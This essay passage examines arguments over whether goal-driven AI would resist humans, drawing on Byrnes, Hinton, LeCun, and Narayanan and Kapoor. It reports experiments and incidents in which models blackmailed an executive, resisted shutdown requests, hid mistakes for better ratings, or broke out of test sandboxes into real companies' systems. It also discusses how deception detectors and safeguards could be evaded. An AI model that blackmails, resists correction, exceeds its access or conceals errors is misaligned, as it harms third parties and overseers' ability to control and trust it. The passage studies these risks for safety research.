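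A program trained with a reward uses all its ability to get it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes imagines training AlphaZero with a reward of −1 for winning and +1 for losing. This tiny change to the code would make the program superhuman at losing a board game instead of winning it. Anything the reward function leaves out matters to the system only as a means to something else. Byrnes therefore expects a powerful agent with the wrong reward function to feel "callous indifference" to whether people live or die. If a company rewarded an AI only for a higher share price, the AI might run the business well for a year or two, then hack the stock exchange to raise the price and stop anyone from repairing the computers.

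MuZero supports the sceptics' point that intelligence doesn't create hostility, and Byrnes's point that it doesn't create kindness. It is less useful as an illustration of Hawkins's map, because MuZero learns only what helps it predict rewards, values and its own moves. Without rewards, it would lack knowledge as well as goals. The neocortex also learns by predicting sensory input, and LLMs learn a lot by predicting text, so a system could have extensive knowledge without having any goals.

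According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to develop world models that predict what will happen and choose the best actions. A system can't choose the best action without some standard of what is good. For this, LeCun has proposed a built-in "intrinsic cost" module that works much like a reward function. Byrnes calls this proposal cursory and flawed, and says the same of Hawkins's account of the older brain, but he gives both men credit for having a proposal at all. All three agree that someone has to supply the goals, but they disagree about how hard it is to supply safe ones.

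### Does self-protection have to be built in?

Hawkins and Byrnes disagree mainly about what would make a machine protect itself. Hawkins thinks it would do so only if someone designed it to, while Byrnes thinks any lasting goal is enough, and illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and its owner walks over to ask for tea instead. The robot evaluates this change by its current goal, as an AI facing retraining would. Hearing the new order would mean no coffee, so turning off its microphone serves that goal better. The robot has this incentive even though nobody designed it to ignore later instructions or gave it a survival instinct.

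A designer could remove the problem by making the robot want to fetch coffee unless its owner says otherwise. Byrnes agrees that designers should aim for something like this but doubts they know how to install such a goal exactly. The part that judges plans may be simple code with no understanding of what an owner is, or a trained network that has learned only roughly what its designers meant. Safeguards have a similar weakness. A program that blocks an AI from copying itself is much less intelligent than the AI. If copying would help the AI achieve its goals, it will look for a way around the program.

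Hawkins's view is therefore safe to rely on only if designers can specify goals precisely. Byrnes's view requires that some mistakes, though not all, leave an AI with a lasting goal that conflicts with what people want. The coffee robot example shows how that could happen but doesn't show how often it would.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Emily Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were badly designed.

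If he is right about all of this, agents with no survival instinct and no wish to dominate broke into another company's computers because it helped with their task. They behaved more like Russell's robot than like the obedient machines of the 2019 article. However, even Christiano, who finds the hack alarming, says the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The incident is evidence that an ordinary task can lead an AI to break into computers, but not that it leads an AI to treat people as enemies.

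Later in October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction at an event in Seoul. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun argued present AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and that progress will be too gradual for a superhuman AI to appear suddenly. These claims concern ability and speed, whereas in 2019 he and Zador had made a bolder claim about motives, that even an AI able to take over wouldn't want to. Someone could accept everything LeCun said in Seoul and still expect a much more capable AI to resist shutdown.

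### AI that only predicts or advises

If lasting goals would make AI a threat, people could try to build AI without any. Hawkins's map analogy suggests a system that answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers. Engineers could ask it which alloy would best survive on Mars, and it would have no goal that depended on whether they used it.

Byrnes was enthusiastic about this idea for a month or two before he changed his mind, partly because he came to doubt that a system that learns only by prediction would be capable enough. When people face a hard problem, they break it into parts, try an approach, and drop it if it isn't working. Byrnes thinks they learn these habits because productive thoughts bring reward. Without that reward, a prediction-only system would have no way to learn which lines of thought are worth pursuing. Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning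 to make LLMs better at long reasoning, which gives his view some support.

Rewarding an AI for thinking well doesn't have to give it a goal that lasts for years. Developers could reward a theorem prover for finding a valid proof within an hour and for nothing that happens afterwards. If its learned goal extended no further than that hour, it would gain little by acquiring money or hiding copies of itself. Byrnes thinks it may be possible to build an AGI whose only goal is to design a better solar cell, and that wouldn't take over the world to do it. He also notes that people have a mixture of motives, only some of which are about the distant future, and that societies of such people still developed science and a global economy. Brain-like AGI might be able to do the same with a similar mixture, though he says nobody yet knows how to produce it.

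An AI can be useful, and even very capable, without pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences. This is a better argument for the sceptics than the one about evolution, because it doesn't depend on where motives come from.

An adviser without lasting goals could still do harm. A forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which then makes the bank fail. If developers trained a system on the results of its own published forecasts, it might learn to favour predictions that come true because it made them. They could reduce this risk by training it only on past events, or by keeping its forecasts from anyone who could affect the outcome, but the second precaution would make the forecasts less useful.

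Byrnes's more practical objection is that customers want AI that acts. He imagines unlimited copies of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, available for a dollar an hour. A customer could tell each copy to found and run a new company, and a system that only gave business advice couldn't compete with that. Byrnes doubts that the world would agree to build only advisers without overwhelming proof that agents would cause a catastrophe. The strongest LLMs already work as agents, so most companies have not waited for the question to be settled.

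The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about competition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that careless companies often lose in the market, especially when regulators can punish them. They cite the self-driving car industry, where the cautious Waymo became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media companies faced much weaker pressure, because the harm done by recommendation algorithms is hard to prove.

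Competition could reward a company whose agent behaved well only until it was strong enough to resist correction, because a hidden goal, unlike a crash, is not easy to notice or to blame on a particular company.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also have an argument that doesn't depend on an AI's goals. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Early humans had much the same bodies and brains as people today, but only people today have the knowledge and tools to alter the climate. AI is another tool, so an AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working without it.

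They think chess gives a misleading idea of how far AI can surpass such people. A human adds almost nothing to a chess program, largely because chess, unlike most work, rewards very fast calculation. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits how accurate anyone can be, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

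The prediction about persuasion is too narrow to support much of the argument. An AI no more persuasive than a skilled human could still talk to millions of people at once and pay people to help it. People who use AI to keep up with a dangerous system are protected only if their own AI is trustworthy, because relying more on an AI with the same hidden goals makes them weaker.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep power from an AI until it has earned their trust. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research might settle it. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was similar. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about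 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Research can't resolve the risk of nuclear war this way, because that risk depends on how events unfold.

Testing AIs in small jobs would catch the shoplifting robot. Pinker expects a very intelligent AI to understand what its owners want to see, but if it had other aims, such tests might not catch it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AIs to look for signs of deceit. These methods help, but people disagree about whether they will be enough against an AI much more capable than its examiners.

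The pair revised some of their views after the incidents of 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they say they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. These concessions are significant because the pair's earlier argument relied on organisations giving AI access to important systems one step at a time, but the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them.

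They maintain that events have supported another of their predictions, that warning signs would appear before disaster. The agents' behaviour became public when the agents were bad at hiding it and far from able to cause serious harm. That gives companies a chance to improve their controls, provided the next generation of agents isn't much better at hiding.

In a 2026 conversation with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI's largest effects, good and bad, will take decades because so many things have to go right between a rise in capability and its use across the economy. This is plausible for a hospital or a bank, which has to change how it works before it can get much out of AI. The argument is less reassuring about an agent that breaks into a computer system, because the agent doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it.

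## Would a brain-like design be safer?

In people, the steering subsystem seems to produce affection, guilt and the wish to help, as well as hunger and fear. If scientists could work out how, engineers might give a machine the same motives. This research belongs to a different branch of neuroscience from the search for the cortex's learning algorithm.

### Social drives in the hypothalamus

Researchers know most about social drives in mice, where they can use light to switch on chosen neurons. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard activated one group of neurons at the front of the hypothalamus in such males, and the males groomed the pups instead. David Anderson's laboratory had already found neurons in another part of the hypothalamus that, when switched on, made male mice attack females and even inanimate objects.

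Loneliness seems to work like hunger. Asterisk describes a circuit, also studied in Dulac's laboratory, that makes isolation unpleasant for a mouse, drives it to look for company, and makes it especially sociable when it finds some.

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes notes that researchers have been just as successful at finding cell groups for aggression as for parenting, so copying the whole hypothalamus would copy both. Byrnes expects human friendship and the sense of justice to start from similar cell groups, but that is an extrapolation from rodents.

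Compassion means wanting another creature to be well and finding some way to bring that about, whereas grooming a pup could be a fixed routine. Rats may be capable of compassion. In one experiment, they chose the arm of a T-shaped maze that helped another rat. In another, they freed trapped rats, but only those they were friendly towards. Byrnes admits there may be a simpler explanation. Perhaps rats squeak when they are happy and other rats find the sound rewarding.

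### How a brain could reward compassion

Byrnes proposes a mechanism for human compassion in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The steering subsystem doesn't represent concepts such as "friend" or "bad news", so it has to rely on Thought Assessors, which learn to predict its reactions.

Suppose Tom turns to Maria, looking upset. Inborn detectors in Maria's brainstem respond to his face and voice and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about a person". This signal directs her attention to Tom and, for a fraction of a second, away from the state of her own body. During that moment, the feelings she associates with Tom become active in her cortex. An assessor that learned to recognise Maria's own displeasure now responds to his. Because the "person" signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the displeasure as someone else's.

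Another signal marks Tom as a friend or an enemy, and Maria's level of arousal reflects how much the encounter matters to her. In simplified form,

social reward = importance × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

In this example, friendship ranges from 1 for a close friend to −1 for an enemy. If Tom's apparent pleasure is −4 and the importance is 0.5, Maria gets a reward of −2 when he is a friend, so she wants to cheer him up. When he is an enemy, she gets +2 and enjoys his distress, so the same circuit would produce both compassion and spite.

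Byrnes thinks the circuit would also produce the wish to be liked. It responds most strongly when someone catches Maria's eye, and at that moment the person is usually thinking about her. She therefore learns to want people to be pleased with her in particular.

He is confident about the inborn detectors and the assessors, but calls the social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where in the brain the "person" signal is. Researchers could look for it by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing its connections and testing each target in turn. Until someone does this, engineers who want to copy the social circuits have only a hypothesis to work from.

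### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed giving AI a particular social drive, "maternal instincts". In a Las Vegas talk reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), he said that any clever AI agent would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. He argued that people couldn't keep such an AI submissive, and that the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

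Hinton expects most AIs with such an instinct to keep it even if they could remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die. Part of the argument from instrumental convergence would then work in people's favor, since an AI that cared about people would have a reason to preserve that goal. But it would have just as much reason to preserve a slightly wrong version of the goal, so the developers would have to get the goal right before the AI became powerful enough to resist correction.

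According to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton said it wasn't clear to him how, technically, to give AI maternal instincts. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with the framing, saying people should never give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim head, preferred to build collaborative relationships with AI. Li and Shear give good reasons not to want to depend on AI as a baby depends on its mother, but they don't show that the plan would fail.

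Yann LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun would build in empathy and submission to humans, along with many simple rules, such as not running people over. Hinton's plan depends on empathy, which is harder to specify than the simple rules.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on bodily chemistry that computers lack. TechCentral.ie adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, and might stop when its incentives changed. Byrnes thinks programmers could supply virtual hormones if these turned out to matter. But the worry about incentives doesn't depend on chemistry, because an AI of any design could stop acting kindly once it no longer benefited from doing so.

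In *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, a mother of two criticises maternal instinct as a model for AI. She writes that the instinct sometimes gives way to exhaustion, lasts only weeks or months in some animals, and can turn into domination that looks like care. A reader replies that designers could leave out the tiredness and the competing desires, but raises a harder problem. Mothers also shape what their children want, and a superintelligence could do this to adults, keeping them safe while changing their values to suit its idea of what was good for them.

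Another reader suggests that house cats are the best example of an animal aligning a more intelligent one, partly by exploiting humans' maternal instinct. Cats show that this instinct can extend to another species, but owners also decide whether their cats may go outside or have kittens.

### A caring machine in a small world

When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his idea had begun, he replied, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tested a version in a tiny simulated world, where a few people sometimes get thirsty and someone has to bring them water within two steps. A "child" network earns rewards for a task of its own, which Balogh compares to playing a video game. It can also fetch water, or replace the water if it is poisoned. A "mother" network judges the child's choices and blocks harmful ones until the child has learned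 to judge them itself, and then the mother network is removed.

The child gives each action a care score between 0 and 1. An action that leads to no harm scores 1, one that leaves a request unmet scores 0.2, and poisoning someone scores 0. The score includes later consequences. For example, if the water is poisoned and two steps remain, continuing the game harms nobody yet, but it scores 0.2 because it leaves too little time to help safely. The child may choose only actions that score at least 0.5, unless none do.

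This veto is more reliable than discounting an action's reward. Suppose the child instead multiplied each action's reward by its care score. Fetching water, with a reward of 3 and a care score of 1, would count as 3. Carrying on with the game would count as only a fifth of its reward, but the child would still choose it if that reward exceeded 15. The veto rules out carrying on with the game, however large the reward. In the tests, networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

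Balogh also proves that if neither a network's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to other people, changing which outcomes count as harm does not change what it learns. Someone therefore has to supply concern for others from outside, which agrees with Byrnes's point that MuZero would not develop a sense of justice by itself.

However, the water world contains only 27 kinds of situation, and Balogh defined in advance what counted as harm. The experiments didn't test whether the mother could raise a child more capable than herself. They also depend on a protected veto, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep it. Hinton's proposal depends on the AI wanting to keep its instinct, so the experiments leave his most important claim untested.

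### The NeuroAI roadmap

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) go beyond social drives and consider eight ways brain research might make AI safer.

| Proposal | Possible benefit |
|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the senses | Vision that copes with misleading or unfamiliar images |
| Train virtual animals on recordings of brains and behaviour | Agents that act as cautiously as real animals |
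| Simulate brains in biological detail | A copy of the human mind, including what makes it safe |
| Build larger models of human reasoning | Reasoning that people can check |
| Train AI further on brain recordings | Concepts closer to those people use |
| Repeat the stages of evolution in training | Basic social habits before advanced abilities |
| Infer the brain's reward functions | Goals based on human drives |
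| Apply neuroscientists' methods to AI | Better ways to see what a network is doing |

The proposal to infer the brain's reward functions is the most relevant to whether AI would turn against people. Mineault and colleagues point out that the brain has many separate drives, some of which yield less reward as they are satisfied. A thirsty person values the first glass of water far more than the tenth. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them, including people. An AI that got less and less reward from each extra paperclip would have much less reason to do this. It might still resist shutdown, because even an agent that wants only ten paperclips a day has to stay switched on to get them.

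The brain's goals are hard to infer from recordings of its activity. Neuroscientists often train artificial networks on different tasks and check which network's activity best matches the brain's. In one study of people listening to podcasts, a network that predicted the next word matched their brain activity no better than one that translated German into English, although the listeners spoke only English. A close match is therefore poor evidence that the brain has the same goal as the network. Mineault and colleagues found that vision models' scores on such comparisons had hardly improved in six years.

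Progress since 2024 has been clearer in measurement, where tracing neurons has become faster and producing connectomes cheaper. Work on social rewards consists mainly of theories, such as Byrnes's (last revised in May 2026), and small experiments, such as Balogh's. Neither Byrnes nor Balogh has put a reward function taken from a real brain into a capable AI.

### Designing a reward function

Byrnes wants reward function design to become a research field. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to get more of it. He finds three existing ideas interesting.

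Curiosity rewards an agent for finding things its world model failed to predict, which encourages it to explore even when it gets no other reward. But a curious AI could find people fascinating without caring whether they suffered.

Reward shaping adds hints on the way to a distant goal. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* explains that the true measure of success is often just 1 or 0, which is hard to learn from, so experts look for more frequent rewards by trial and error. These can mislead the agent. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an AI that got points for hitting targets learned to circle through the same few targets instead of finishing the race. A safer method adds

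γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step, where Φ is the designer's rating of a situation. Over a whole run these bonuses cancel out, apart from a fixed amount that depends on where the agent started, so going in circles gains nothing. The agent learns faster but its best strategy stays the same. For that reason, this kind of shaping can't make an indifferent agent care about people.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. If someone on a diet keeps eating cake, they may value cake more than their health, or they may lack willpower, and we can't tell which from their behaviour alone. Mineault and colleagues add that current methods work only for small problems and rely on doubtful assumptions about how rational people are.

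Byrnes argues that the field doesn't yet have the concepts to explain how human social instincts work, and he would like researchers to find dozens more ideas. In *Reward Function Design*, he attributes much of the problem to rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and its results, as nearly all rewards in AI do.

### An AI that works for approval

Suppose a company rewards an AI accountant with its customers' ratings out of 10, and the AI makes a mistake. If it confesses, the customer gives it a 4. If it hides the mistake and the customer never notices, it gets a 9. If the customer finds out, it gets a penalty of −20. Let q be the chance of discovery. Hiding the mistake pays if

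9(1 − q) − 20q > 4

which is true whenever q is below about 17%. Raising the penalty to −100 lowers the limit to about 5%, but no penalty works if the AI is sure that nobody will find out. The company meant to punish lying, but it can punish only the lies it discovers. As the AI becomes better at hiding mistakes, a penalty that once kept it honest stops working.

A more powerful AI could also get good ratings without caring about anyone, by flattering customers or changing the scores in the database. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that kidnaps people's families to force them to give positive feedback.

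People want approval too, but most of them don't betray their friends whenever they could get away with it. To explain why, Byrnes imagines a supernatural being that offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant. In his theory, the human reward function responds to thoughts as well as to visible results. It also learns what a person is only when people are present, so it never learns from their absence to disregard their suffering.

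Engineers could try to imitate this with a detector that reads an AI's internal activity and penalises plans to deceive. They could stop the detector from changing once it worked well, but training might then teach the AI to plan deception in a form the detector couldn't detect. People do something similar when they avoid thinking about who suffered to make a cheap shirt.

One reader suggests that an AI should treat its reward as evidence about what is valuable, not as the valuable thing itself. The AI would then have a reason to avoid drastic, irreversible actions, because the evidence could be wrong. The developers would still have to define what the reward was evidence of.

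### What could go wrong with a copy

Human brains also produce psychopaths and tyrants. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war and favour their own groups, and that even choosing someone like Gandhi as a model would raise hard questions. They therefore want to copy selected abilities, such as cooperation, and leave out drives such as aggression. This may be difficult, because changing one sign in Byrnes's circuit turns compassion into spite. Designers would also have to make sure that the AI's "person" signal responded to humans and that the AI regarded them as friends. Otherwise, it might come to treat other AIs as its own kind.

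Another problem is that human kindness may depend on people being able to restrain one another. A reader of the essay on maternal instinct points out that relations between people stay stable partly because no individual is much stronger than the rest. Human kindness is encouraging evidence, but almost all of it comes from people who needed others. A superintelligence with human social drives might behave more like an absolute ruler than a good neighbour.

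Continual learning could also undo a good upbringing, so Byrnes thinks designers should mostly disregard an AGI's "childhood". Balogh's answer is to reject any update that would stop the network from making the required judgements about care. This is practical with 27 kinds of situation, but nobody could list every situation a superintelligence might meet.

One of Byrnes's examples suggests that early values may last longer than he expects. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want it to change their desires, and some alcoholics take medicine to help them stop drinking. In these cases, learned values override the brain's reward function. An AI that had learned to care about people might protect its values in the same way, as Hinton hopes, but so could an AI that had learned the wrong values.

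Developers might catch wrong values by inspecting the system. Unlike neuroscientists, they could record every artificial neuron and change any of them. But the AI's world model might contain millions of unlabeled entries. At ten minutes per entry, an expert would need more than 80 years of full-time work to understand a million of them. Other AIs could speed this up, but the system would keep changing as they worked. Byrnes adds that some knowledge, such as a charismatic salesperson's feel for customers, may be too hard to describe.

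Research on social drives could also help people build the dangerous system. It is probably less risky than research on how the cortex learns, but the steering subsystem that produces kindness also rewards play and exploration, which help young animals acquire skills. Engineers who learned how these rewards work could use them to build a more capable agent without compassion. Research on social drives already has institutional ties to AGI development. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* lists Byrnes's affiliation as Astera, the non-profit whose own team is trying to build human-like AGI.

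### Are language models safer?

Byrnes thinks LLMs are safer than brain-like AGI would be, because most of their abilities come from imitation. An LLM learns to produce what a person would have written, whether or not that serves any goal, whereas a child copies people for a reason, such as wanting to be like someone they admire. If a programmer asks an LLM to remove the memory leaks from a file, it will usually repair the code, as a person would. An agent that searched for any action that satisfied the request might instead delete all the code, since that would also remove the leaks. Byrnes admits that LLMs occasionally do such things too.

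A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* disagrees about where this good behaviour comes from. Human writing includes lies and threats as well as helpful advice, so an LLM that imitates it could behave in many ways. The commenter argues that reinforcement learning selects among these and is responsible for most of the alignment. Developers write long descriptions of how a model should behave, and another LLM uses them to score the model's answers. If the commenter is right, rewards can produce decent behaviour, at least in systems that start from human writing. But the good behaviour of LLMs would also depend on developers getting the rewards right.

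An LLM that behaves like a person may still have very different motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that strange motives could be reliable enough, just as image-recognition systems are useful even though they make mistakes no person would. But it calls relying on such motives in a smarter-than-human AI "extremely dangerous".

Initially training LLMs on human writing may still make them safer for now, and a brain-like AGI would lack that advantage. But a brain-like AGI would have an explicit reward function, so if its designers ever learned how to write a concern for people, they would at least know where to put it.

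## What tests and incidents with existing AI show about conflict with humans

Researchers have put many LLMs in situations where people were about to replace them or switch them off. In 2026, several models also broke into real organisations' computers during tests. Nobody can test a brain-like AGI yet, so these results are the closest we have to a test of the argument that an agent with a goal will resist shutdown.

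### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email at an invented company. In the best-known scenario, it read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) recounts a more extreme version, which the researchers called "highly improbable". An executive was stuck in a room with falling oxygen and temperature, and the model often failed to report the emergency.

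The researchers designed the blackmail scenario to leave the model few other ways to keep its position, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in a real office. Explicit instructions not to harm people reduced the blackmail but did not end it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that it was probably being tested. The researchers sorted the runs afterwards and did not control what the model thought, so the comparison doesn't prove that suspecting a test caused the lower rate. But it is a reason to be careful with reassuring results from any test that a model can recognise.

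Newer models do much better on this scenario. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on models from several companies. The models clearly refused to pass secrets to a competitor, and in the blackmail scenario they mostly refused or ran out of space while seeming to refuse. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder, less widely known scenarios, since developers have had the published ones for a year.

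Some evidence suggests that the improvement goes beyond one memorised answer. Anthropic reduced the rate of harmful behaviour in these tests to zero by training a model on conversations in which it advised a user about an ethical dilemma. Those conversations involved no company, tools or threat to the model. But better behaviour in the blackmail scenario evidently doesn't guarantee honesty at work. When Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces in 2026, it found agents that altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person's stand-in.

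### Asking a model to stop

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known shutdown tests in 2025. A model worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would shut it down. If it still answered later questions, the researchers counted it as resisting. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and that resistance reached 97% in some cases despite instructions not to interfere.

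*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well be evidence against widespread resistance. A model might also carry on because it couldn't tell whether the questions or the shutdown took priority. Confusion is a less convincing explanation of the 97% figure, since those instructions told the models not to interfere.

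Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models on ordinary programming work. They cut recordings of agents at random points, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what the model did next. Testing each model on 150 tasks, with six wordings of the request and ten positions, produced 63,000 trials. The models could use a tool to check the request's digital signature and tell whether it came from their operator or an impostor.

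The models didn't comply with requests to stop in 0.8% of trials on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Of the roughly 1,200 failures, about 300 came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine.

The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without the signature tool. In another test, they planted a request to stop in files and data that the agent was reading, where an attacker might put one. Stopping counted as an error in this test. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

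| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

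Claude Fable 5 looks fairly resistant in the middle column but perfectly obedient in the column before it. Some of the resistance recorded in earlier tests may therefore have been caution about forged messages, and operators want models to have that caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom ignored a real request to stop, but an attacker could easily have stopped it with a forged one.

The wording of the message also affected how much the models resisted. On the developer sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop. Across all seven models, the message that met the least resistance in every set of tasks said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work. This fits a model whose goal is to finish its task, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. A model whose goal was its own survival should have resisted here too, although this message, unlike most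 of the others, didn't mention stopping or termination.

The models' own explanations are consistent with this. In 39% of the failures on Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious, and in 22% it put the task first. When a message said that the budget was nearly gone and ordered Kimi to stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 18.5% of the failures on the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than defiance. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a stated reason may not be the real one. In many of the failures, the model gave no reason.

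Two other LLMs also rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark transcripts averaged about 0.95 or more once they included the request to stop. The developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for a collection of genuine conversations. Models complied less often in these more natural sessions than on SWE-bench but more often than on Terminal-Bench, so the results show no simple link between realism and resistance. However, the models under test may have judged the transcripts differently from the two LLMs that rated them.

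The method has a larger gap because it measures only what a model does after a request arrives, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

### Break-ins during security tests

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth incident, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as severe. In September, Anthropic analysed the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

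All four incidents began as exercises in which a model had to break into an invented target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the main public repository for Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records. An internal research model entered an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it realised the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the test software didn't let it quit. The model then broke into an outside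 machine.

Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and shown bias in reading the evidence. It found no attempt to conceal their actions, no coordination with other AIs and no goal beyond the exercise. The Opus 4.6 case is especially hard to explain by a wish to stay switched on, because the model kept trying to stop.

To find out what caused the behaviour, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with changes. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the incident's evidence one piece at a time judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model much more likely to mention that it might be, but hardly changed what it did. It abandoned its original route to publishing the software only when it received an explicit message that the system was live.

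Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, and further proof made no difference. But a notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate at which it engaged with the company's site from 69% to 23%, and a firm message from the operator reduced it to zero. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. This behavior fits a system that carries on with what it is doing, rather than one hostile to the people in charge, which would have had no reason to obey the operator's message.

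Anthropic is judging its own products, and it has already changed its assessment once, having described the incidents in July as closer to operational failures. One of its later findings is also in some tension with the verdict on concealment. When the question included a promise that operators wouldn't read the reply, 27% of Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic calls the effect small, but it suggests that the model's answers to its operators were not fully frank. METR, an independent evaluator, is investigating all four incidents.

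McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treats the break-ins as containment failures that ordinary security practice could have prevented. That is right about these four cases, since a properly isolated model couldn't have reached anyone. But it doesn't cover a separate incident mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

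Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise that had no solution within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Whenever the newer models did so, they had correctly said that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore can't show how they would behave if they thought the victims were real. It does show the danger of a model deciding that its actions don't matter in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had decided the same thing while on the real internet.

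### How often models cheat

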